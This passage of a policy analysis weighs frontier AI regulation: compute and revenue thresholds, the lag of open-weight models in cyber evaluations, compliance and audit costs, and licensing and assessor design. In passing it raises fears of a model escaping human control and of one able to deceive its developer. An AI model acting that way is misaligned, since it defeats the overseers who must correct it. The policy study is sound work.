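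AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI did not adapt its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, found a longer lag for one model, judging DeepSeek V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier overall. In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a model released six months earlier. The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October, is for GLM-5.3.

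| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 in networks |
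| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

All of these results are consistent with a lag of four to eight months, but the lag could still change. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat these jumps.

Size thresholds would miss some of the developers close behind the leaders. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, 3 per cent below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. Revenue thresholds have the same problem. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, about a fifth of California's threshold, yet its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Both companies are Chinese and might ignore an American law whatever its threshold,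 but an American start-up could learn the same methods.

Supporters of a high threshold reasonably reply that the law doesn't need to cover every model with a dangerous ability, as long as it covers the first one. If a large developer has to test for the ability and report it, everyone else gets several months' warning before an open-weight model can do the same. Defenders could use that time to repair software.

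The warning is less useful in biology, where defences take longer to prepare, and useless if a small project with a new method develops a dangerous capability first.

### A threshold that officials can only raise

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

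The bill does not explain the restriction, but the forecasts suggest one reason for it. A fixed computation threshold covers more models every year, so officials need a way to exempt the harmless ones. A power to lower the threshold would also let officials extend the law to companies that Congress had chosen to leave out. Because officials cannot lower it, a start-up planning a run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and its investors can rely on the start-up staying outside the law's scope unless a new statute changes that.

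The drawback is that the law cannot adapt to more efficient training. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk and nobody else, taking account of advances in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is usually a reason to raise a computation threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Suppose a review found that a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could help an amateur make a pathogen. The Under Secretary could publish the finding, but only Congress could lower the threshold. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year, it falls to a ninth in the two years between reviews.

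A mistaken increase might also be hard to reverse, because the text grants no power to lower the threshold. The European Commission has more freedom, because the European law lets it amend its threshold in response to technical change, such as algorithmic improvements.

Congress could let officials lower the threshold only after they had published evidence of a dangerous ability in a model below it. Lowering it would place little burden on newcomers, because the bill's lowest tier requires only reports. But if officials also had to give 180 days' notice, the lower threshold would take effect at about the time the next open-weight model with the same ability was released.

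### Other triggers

Lawmakers could add a capability test and cover any model that meets either the test or the computation threshold. An early version of California's SB 1047 did this by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced this clause with the $100 million cost condition. According to the LawAI paper, the change reversed the bill's effect over time, because the first version would have extended coverage to more efficient models, while the final version would have exempted models that were cheap to train.

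The abandoned clause would have been hard to apply. The first model in Epoch's data above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was Grok-3, released in February 2025, so developers would have had to compare their models with a 2024 model that nobody was known to have built. The clause would also have reached smaller and smaller firms, because at the rates in the earlier example, the cost of matching the 2024 standard would fall to $216,000 by 2028. General benchmark scores are a poor reason to burden such small firms, since the benchmarks measure school subjects and programming more than danger.

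A test for a particular danger, such as help with a pathogen, would be a better second trigger and could also cover specialised models. Heim and Koessler's two-stage filter would limit the number of tests by using training compute to select which models to test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also favours this approach. A filter at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would include both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5. A newcomer would know before training that its model had to be tested, but not whether the heavier duties would apply afterwards. If the government published the test and ran it free of charge, the newcomer could at least try it on unfinished versions of the model.

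Another fix is to set the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning find that such a threshold would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the regulator's work manageable. It would also help newcomers, because it would rise as the leaders' training runs grew. But a newcomer cannot see how much computation its rivals have used, so officials would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce a threshold in advance, perhaps every January.

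A threshold set relative to the largest training run eventually exempts models that have not become any safer. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and efficiency improves threefold, the minimum effective computation for a model to be covered rises almost 14-fold a year. Effective computation is raw computation adjusted for better methods. A model that could help make a pathogen would soon be exempt, although its abilities had not changed.

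Whether that matters depends on the law's purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish models that go beyond what AI has done before from models above a fixed level of risk. They prefer to regulate the first group, mainly so governments can see what is coming. A relative threshold is suited to that purpose and to addressing fears that an unprecedented model will escape human control, but not to addressing a known danger that gets cheaper to create every year.

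Governments can also designate models one at a time. The European Commission may decide that a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers seven criteria, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. Designation could cover an efficient model that falls just below the threshold, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

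Officials have to decide whether to designate an open-weight model before its weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That left officials 11 days. Designation is also the least predictable trigger for a newcomer, which could follow every published rule and still be designated. Giving developers the right to a binding answer in advance would help.

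| Trigger | Dangerous models it tends to miss | When a newcomer knows its duties |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of computation | Efficient, copied and specialised models | Before training |
| Fixed computation or similar general performance | Specialised models | After testing the finished model |
| Test for a particular danger | Models with dangers nobody has thought to test | After testing the finished model |
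| Fraction of the largest training run | Smaller models with abilities that are no longer new | Before training, if officials publish the figure |
| Case-by-case designation | Models released before officials act | When officials decide |

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

General scores cannot show whether small projects are dangerous. Kimi K2.5 may equal Grok 4 on Epoch's index and still be much better or worse at helping someone make a weapon. To find out, researchers would need to run the same danger tests on models above and below the thresholds, train each model further to bring out hidden abilities, and get the true computation figures from the developers. For each dangerous ability, they should record which model had it first and how much later a model below the thresholds had it too. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that governments can do part of this work, but it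 focused on cyber abilities.

Exempting small developers would be reasonable if, over several years, every dangerous ability appeared first in a model above the threshold and reached smaller models only after defenders had prepared. This would be true even if the threshold missed many capable models. But if a model trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP greatly improved amateurs' results in a well-run biology trial before any larger model did, the exemption would be unsafe for biology, even if it worked well for hacking.

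## What compliance costs, and whom it drives out

The usual reason for exempting small developers, even though some of their models may be dangerous, is that they could not afford to comply. Whether they could depends on what compliance costs, and many published figures come from people who wanted a law passed or stopped.

### Why a fixed cost falls hardest on small firms

A fixed compliance cost is one that is no lower for a smaller firm. A start-up needs a lawyer to read the statute just as Google does, and testing whether a model can help make a pathogen takes about the same work no matter who trained the model.

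Suppose the duties cost every developer $10 million a year. A laboratory that spends $20 million a year would lose half its budget. A firm that spends $1 billion over three years, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, would lose 3 per cent, and one that spends $10 billion over three years would lose 0.3 per cent.

For a company that wants to compete at the frontier, though, $10 million is a small part of the total cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and projections that each model will cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. $10 million is 0.3 to 1 per cent of that projected cost, so a start-up that can raise $1 billion can pay it. The cost of processors and staff keeps out the others, whatever the law requires.

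Compliance costs therefore matter most when a law covers developers well below the frontier. This could happen soon in Europe, because the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has no revenue test and the $20 million laboratory could afford a training run of that size, at about $3.5 million in computation. The American state laws apply their heavier duties only to much larger firms.

### European figures, and what they measure

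The best-known European figures mostly don't concern frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission published a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies, which estimated the cost of compliance at 17 per cent of investment in AI, according to DataGuidance. Much of the argument that followed was about the quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, checking and correcting a product. CEPS (2021) put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance.

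The highest set-up cost and one year's maintenance together come to about €400,000, a figure critics of the law repeated widely. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that this sum would take 40 per cent of the profit of a firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10 per cent margin. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, estimated that it would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025.

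CEPS replied that a company pays the full amount only if it has no such system already, and that later products cost less. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff had left this cost out of their own assessment because most companies that make AI systems already had such a system. That is more plausible for a medical-device maker than for a two-year-old start-up. But the duty applies to high-risk uses of AI, so none of these figures gives the cost of training a large general-purpose model. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) still cites both the €400,000 and the 17 per cent as reasons why firms might look for ways around the law.

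The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates what developers of general-purpose models would spend to comply with the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had an interest in a low estimate, but it set out its assumptions in detail. For each model, a developer would need to pay five extra staff for at least three months, hire an outside evaluator, and spend €360,000 on documentation and quality management.

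| Training computation (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

From the first row to the last, the investment grows 33-fold and the compliance cost only 1.7-fold, so most of the cost is fixed.

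The Future Society called these costs negligible, but two of its assumptions lead it to understate the burden on a newcomer. It compares them with development costs that include the full price of buying the processors, whereas a start-up may rent them. At 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, compliance costs about 15 per cent of the $7 million it would have taken to rent the computation in 2024. It also counts only the extra staff needed by a company that already has a team testing its models for dangers. A start-up without a team would have to hire one. Other assumptions raise the estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after the model fails the first. Even if the true cost were twice the estimate, it would be about €2 million for a model of this size, roughly a tenth of the annual budget of the $20 million laboratory.

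### American figures

Official analyses of the state laws contain little about developers' costs, because legislatures mainly want to know what a bill will cost the state. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected SB 53 to cost the state's Department of Justice about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. It gave no estimate for developers, although the version of the bill it examined still required an annual audit from 2030.

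A law on the uses of AI can cost public bodies far more. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* collected state agencies' cost estimates for a broad bill on automated decisions. The University of California's health system alone expected $42 million in one-time costs, and the State Water Board feared that the bill's definition might cover Excel workbooks.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the burden on frontier developers when it proposed, under President Biden's executive order, that they report to it every quarter. It expected the reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. The blog post *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* calculates that each company would spend 333 hours a year if there were 15. Three trade associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bureau's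 estimate was far too low. Their members would have had to do the reporting, which gave them a reason to object, but they also knew more than the bureau about how companies work.

The rule never produced a body of completed reports to count, so no one can tell from the bureau's records who was right. Official paperwork estimates have been wrong in both directions. The same post cites a review of 200 of them, in which Congress's auditors found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

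Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate a developer's workload from the text of the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These figures are guesses, because no company had yet complied with the law, and New York has since amended it. But Rinehart was arguing that the bill was a burden, so his highest figure is useful as a sceptic's estimate. At $300 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $843,000, or about 4 per cent of the laboratory's $20 million budget.

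Few companies would currently pay any of these costs. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the European duties for the largest models apply to 5 to 15 companies worldwide. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted fewer than ten developers with models trained with more than 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If 15 companies each spent $10 million a year on compliance, the total would be $150 million, less than the cost of many single training programmes.

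### The price of an audit

Writing reports costs much less than having outsiders check them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of audit and estimates their prices "with very high uncertainty". The table compares these prices with the budgets of the three firms in the first example, treating "several million dollars" as $5 million.

| Audit | Estimated price | $20 million a year | $1 billion over three years | $10 billion over three years |
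|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, a few weeks or months | $300,000–600,000 | 1.5–3% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.01–0.02% |
| Level 2, several months | $1 million or more | 5% or more | 0.3% or more | 0.03% or more |
| Levels 3 and 4, continuous | Several million dollars a year | 25% | 1.5% | 0.15% |

These prices come from AVERI, a non-profit institute that OpenAI's former policy chief set up to promote such audits, so it has an interest in making them look affordable. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists the AI Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, among AVERI's funders, and says some employees of frontier companies have donated too. AVERI says it does not want to become a large auditing business.

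The cheap audit provides much less safety. At Level 1, the auditor runs standard tests but largely takes the company's word for everything else, so it could not detect a secret training run. A Level 2 auditor looks for direct evidence and should catch careless work or selectively reported results. Only Level 3 is meant to catch most deliberate concealment, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it as very difficult today and Level 4 as infeasible. Accepting Level 1 audits from small developers saves them money but requires trusting them more.

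### The price of a test

Running a model through ordinary benchmarks costs little. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. Thoroughly testing the limits of a model's abilities costs much more, because reasoning models do better the longer they work. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

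A tight testing budget can also make a dangerous model look safe. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that longer tasks need larger budgets, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. A poor developer might then honestly report that its model had failed at a complex cyberattack, even though an attacker who could pay for more computation could use the model to complete it.

These figures can replace the $10 million in the first example. Rinehart's $843,000, a Level 1 audit at $450,000 and $2 million for testing add up to about $3.3 million a year. That is 16 per cent of the small laboratory's budget, 1 per cent for the firm spending $1 billion over three years, and 0.1 per cent for the one spending $10 billion. Replacing the Level 1 audit with a continuous audit at $5 million raises the total to about $7.8 million, or 39, 2.3 and 0.2 per cent. So $10 million is too high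 for a disclosure law with a light audit but close to right for the strictest package, and either package would badly hurt the small laboratory. Both totals leave out the cost of waiting for approval and of any compulsory insurance, which for a frontier developer could exceed all the other costs.

### When a law covers everyone

Nobody has measured how many AI developers a safety law has driven out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is the best indication of what can happen when costly duties apply to firms of every size.

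*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. When the GDPR took effect, more than a third of the available apps left the store. The number of new apps then fell by 47.2 per cent. In a separate survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it.

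Janßen and colleagues found that higher costs keep out popular products as well as unwanted ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. They explain that developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed. If ten apps each have a one in ten chance of earning $150,000 and otherwise earn nothing, each is worth $15,000 on average. Developers will build all ten if an app costs $10,000, but none if compliance raises the cost to $20,000. The public then loses the likely success along with the nine failures. Investors in AI start-ups face the same uncertainty on a much larger scale.

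The study acknowledges that it had almost no unaffected apps for comparison, because the GDPR applies to any firm that handles Europeans' data, wherever the firm is based. Some of the decline may therefore have had other causes. Besides raising costs, the GDPR reduced many developers' revenue by limiting targeted advertising, which a duty to publish a safety plan would not do.

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals in European technology firms with deals elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect, and by 30.3 per cent for firms up to three years old. Some investors may have moved their money to America, which would make the gap larger than the true loss, but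 a comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

We can't infer the effects of a frontier law from either percentage, because many app developers are individuals for whom a few thousand dollars matters, while a firm in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier has already spent $1 billion. The studies are a much better guide to the effects of a law covering every model on Hugging Face, and they are good evidence for exempting most developers.

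### When a law has a sharp threshold

Exempting small firms from a rule can give them a reason to stay small. For example, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for companies whose shares held by outside investors were worth less than $75 million.

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared companies below that threshold with a control group. The exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to lower the share price and so keep a company under the threshold. Some managers seem to have kept their companies small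 to avoid an audit.

In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many labour duties, including setting up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. Far more firms have 49 employees than 50, because productive firms that should have grown stay small to avoid these duties. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) estimated in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that the duties had the same effect as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the country at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

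A threshold discourages growth more when a firm must grow far beyond it to make crossing worthwhile. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier begins at an average of $333 million a year in research spending. If its duties cost $3.3 million a year and every extra dollar of research earned 20 cents of profit, a company just below the line would need to spend another $16.5 million a year, or 5 per cent more, to cover the cost. A company growing from $300 million to $600 million would still cross the line, and only one that planned to stop within that 5 per cent band would have a reason to hold back.

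For a small laboratory near the European threshold, however, duties costing $3.3 million would almost double the price of a training run, so it would have a strong reason to stop at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The French result therefore applies to thresholds that cheap models can reach, and much less to thresholds set in billions of dollars.

France also has thousands of firms near its threshold, while perhaps a dozen AI companies are near any of the thresholds that apply to them. The damage from an AI threshold might be one missing competitor. That loss would not show up as a percentage of GDP, and nobody could distinguish it from a company failing for other reasons.

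### Lighter burdens for newcomers

Audit requirements could increase gradually with a company's size instead of all starting at one sharp threshold. A single audit is hard to split into parts, but the levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* could serve as steps. A company might owe a Level 1 audit when it first becomes large, a Level 2 audit at several times that size, and continuous auditing only when it can easily pay several million dollars. Each step would cost a small fraction of the company's budget, so it would give the company little reason to stop growing. If a Level 1 test shows a dangerous ability, however, the company should move to a higher level at once, whatever its size, because the lighter requirements would otherwise apply to the models that most need checking.

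Lawmakers have more often chosen grace periods. New York postponed enforcement of its law until January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois's duties to publish information and protect whistleblowers also begin then, but large developers have until January 2028 to adopt a framework and hire an auditor (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In Europe, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

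The GDPR is a fair test of this remedy because it took effect two years after it was adopted. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published version of the venture capital study, found much smaller effects during those two years than afterwards. The grace period seems to have postponed the loss rather than prevented it. Many developers probably prepared late, since Google searches for "GDPR" peaked in the quarter the law took effect. But the fall in investment was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so part of it may have come from confusion that clear guidance could have reduced.

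A grace period with a fixed end date also mainly helps companies that exist when the law passes. A start-up that becomes large in 2030 does not benefit from a delay that ended in 2028. For newcomers, the grace period should start when the company first qualifies, as in the FRONTIER Act.

Fees are easier to adjust. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a frontier AI commission proposed in a ballot measure would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would generally cover through fees, assessments and penalties. If the commission cost $30 million and covered ten companies, nine with $10 billion in revenue and one with $500 million, equal fees would be $3 million each. Fees proportional to revenue would be about $166,000 for the smallest company and $3.3 million for each of the others. This change would cost the large companies little and would not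 reduce safety. But it would reduce only the fees a small developer pays, not its own compliance work.

Publicly funded testing would remove a larger cost. In the $3.3 million example, free government tests would save the developer up to $2 million, and a government laboratory can give every model the same large testing budget. AISI and CAISI already test models without waiting for the developer to pay, including Chinese open-weight models. Nobody has shown that public testing brings more companies into the market, and the cost to governments would grow. At $1 million a model, testing the nearly 70 new models a year that Epoch expects above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP between 2027 and 2030 would cost about $70 million a year. That is a lot for a small agency but modest for a government that wants both safety and competition. Public help can easily go unfunded. California's SB 53 set up a group to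 design a public computing cluster, but made those provisions depend on money that the legislature had yet to grant.

Small developers could also share compliance services. For example, a trade body might maintain a standard safety framework and employ one team of testers for ten members. If the team cost $5 million a year, each member would pay $500,000. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The AI Act* describes research into ways for small firms to spread the cost of the European law. Jia, Jin and colleagues' *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* offers some indirect evidence that sharing helps. After the GDPR took effect, American investors made fewer deals in Europe but relied more on joint deals, particularly ones led by European investors. A partner who knew the local rules partly made up for the extra difficulty. Sharing works less well for security,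 because every company has to protect its own weights.

The cheapest way to reduce compliance costs is to remove duplicate requirements. California's and New York's laws now cover the same developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and New York also exempts accredited universities doing academic research. Illinois lets a developer put its required disclosures in a larger document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a new model (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). If one document satisfies all three states, the second and third laws add little cost, and no safety information is lost.

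### What the first years of the state laws could show

California's law has been in force since January 2026, so some developers already know what a framework and its reports cost. The state could ask them how many hours and how much in outside fees each duty required, and how much of the work they would have done anyway. Companies that dislike the law will be tempted to exaggerate, so an auditor could check a sample of the figures against payrolls and invoices.

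Illinois should provide the first real audit prices in 2028. They would be most useful broken down by company size and audit depth, since an average of $1 million could combine the price of a superficial audit at one firm with that of a thorough audit at another. A company with $600 million in revenue would spend less than 0.2 per cent of it on a $1 million audit, so it would be hard to argue that audits close the market to firms of that size. That objection would be serious if the audit cost $20 million.

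Researchers also need to know which companies never reached the threshold. They should collect the actual sizes of training runs, in confidence if necessary, and look for an unusual number of runs just below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They should ask start-ups that closed or changed their plans why they did so, and check the answers with their investors, because many will have run out of money for processors long before they hired anyone to handle compliance. No statistical comparison will be as strong as the French one, because there are so few companies and nearly every large developer does business in all three states, which leaves no obvious control group. Detailed histories of ten or twenty companies may be the best evidence available.

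Congress could also end the experiment early by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would override the Illinois audit requirement, perhaps before the first audit takes place. The act's own audits would be a good substitute if the Commerce Department collected and published their prices.

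## Who grants permission, how long it takes and who gains

A developer that can pay for every test and audit may still be shut out if the authority granting permission is slow, lacks experts or is too influenced by established firms. These problems are hard to predict from the wording of a law, so the best evidence comes from approval systems already in operation, most of them in other industries.

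### Reactors, banks and dangerous germs

At the end of 2016, the American company NuScale Power asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve the design of a small reactor. The commission's staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the commission certified the design in January 2023, about six years after the application. NuScale said that preparing the application had taken more than $500 million and two million hours of work. Some of that money paid for engineering that any careful designer would have done without an approval process.

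By 2023 NuScale had moved on to a more powerful version, which needed its own approval. The commission approved it in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application, so a regulator can get faster once it knows a design. But AI changes much faster than reactor design. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months, and a six-year review would take nine to eighteen times as long.

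People can easily overestimate how much regulation deters new firms, as American banking shows. Investors opened more than 100 new banks a year before the 2008 financial crisis but fewer than one a year on average afterwards, and many people blamed tighter regulation. Using data on bank openings since 1976, the Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich concluded in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014) that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable.

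If the Federal Reserve economists are right, regulation caused at most a quarter of the decline in new banks, and anyone who blamed it for the whole decline overstated its effect at least fourfold. The Federal Reserve regulates banks, so it had an interest in this finding. The estimate still leaves room for a real effect, since a quarter of the decline would be about 25 fewer new banks a year. If the number of AI start-ups fell after a licensing law, researchers would likewise have to separate the law's effect from those of processor prices and investor sentiment.

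Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants to require every AI company to hold a bank-style federal charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A new authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would approve the rest. She has not yet introduced the framework as a bill.

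Congress would be very slow to grant licenses. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and quoted Representative Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". Once a start-up's value passed $1 billion, it would have to go through that process, and established rivals with more lobbyists could try to stop the start-up at every stage.

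The American rules on dangerous pathogens hindered new entrants less than many scientists had feared. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress made laboratories that held certain germs register with the government and submit their staff to security checks. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the change. The numbers of papers, authors and new authors all rose, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions that controlled access.

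But each paper cost two to five times as much research money as before. The rules may not explain all of this, because the government was also spending much more on biodefence, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may use it less efficiently. The extra money probably also helped attract so many new researchers despite the rules. Similar rules for AI might shut universities out unless the government paid for their access and paperwork.

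### Three gates on AI

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering most kinds of generative AI service to the public. Officials call this filing, but it works much like a licence because companies may not launch without it.

The regulator has approved many companies. By the end of 2024 it had listed 302 services, 238 of them added that year. The first group, which opened about two weeks after the rules took effect, included both the internet giant Baidu and Baichuan, a start-up only a few months old. Companies that build an app on a listed model need only a lighter local registration. The lists do not show how long successful applicants waited or how many applicants failed, so nobody can calculate an approval rate from them.

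The Chinese system is weak evidence that requiring permission can reduce catastrophic risk, because it was designed largely for another purpose. Much of the technical standard behind the assessment concerns speech that the state forbids. A model could pass by refusing to answer forbidden political questions and still be able to deceive its developer or attack a power grid.

On 1 March 2024 India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an AI model that was unreliable or still under test. There was no published test for reliability, no application procedure and no deadline for a decision, so developers would not have known how to comply. Founders and investors protested, since almost every AI model is unreliable to some degree. Within days a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and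 did not apply to start-ups, although its text made no such exception. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that asked for warning labels instead of permission.

The American government stopped two models in June 2026 without a licensing law. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos that halted access from 12 June, and lifted them on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Users regained access the next day. Eighteen days is short by the standards of any licensing system, but Anthropic could not have known on 12 June whether the controls would last weeks or years. A large company can survive that uncertainty, but a start-up with one product and three months of cash might have had to dismiss its staff in the first week.

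Amazon gave the warning that led to the controls. It develops its own models, called Nova, according to Broadband Breakfast, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic, and there is no sign that it acted out of rivalry. Still, competitors often know the most about a model's flaws, so an authority that acts on their warnings should have to test the claims itself and tell the accused developer what the evidence is.

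### Who would assess the developers

Governments could avoid building a large agency by licensing private assessors. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that one central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several private bodies should compete on cost, methods and technical standards under government supervision. Under his proposal, developers would choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

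Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes this kind of system. Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal version so far. Unlike Ball's plan, the act would require the largest developers to hire an assessor and would give the protection from lawsuits to the assessor.

An organisation that wanted a licence would have to send the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves most of the rules on independence to later regulations, which must cover conflicts of interest and require assessors to disclose their funding sources.

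Assessors will find it hard to stay independent if developers pay them. An assessor with three clients that each pay $5 million a year would lose a third of its income if a harsh report drove one of them to a competitor. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that set out four levels of audit, recommends standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

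The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of revoking an assessor's licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models the assessor had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the assessor had reported the problem, recommended adequate repairs and been ignored. Suppose a lenient report keeps a $5 million client, and losing the licence would cost the assessor $50 million in future income. A lenient report would then lose the assessor money on average if the chance of exposure exceeded 10 per cent.

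That chance depends on someone checking the assessors' reports. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding, and it would be sensible to choose some of these at random. Otherwise, most lenient reports would come to light only after an accident. The threat of being sued by victims would rarely deter leniency, because licensed assessors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they caused death or serious injury by wilful misconduct, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that. Few small organisations would dare to take the work without some such protection, but it leaves assessors with little to lose except their licence.

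A shortage of assessors could cause more trouble than their leniency. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes its lowest level of assurance as the peak of current practice, so few people have experience of anything deeper. Most outside assessments still rely on public information. Companies that share more usually do so under private contracts and have a lot of influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish. One of the four urgent challenges the paper lists is to increase the number of auditors rapidly without losing quality. Several of the paper's authors work for the few organisations that already test frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research.

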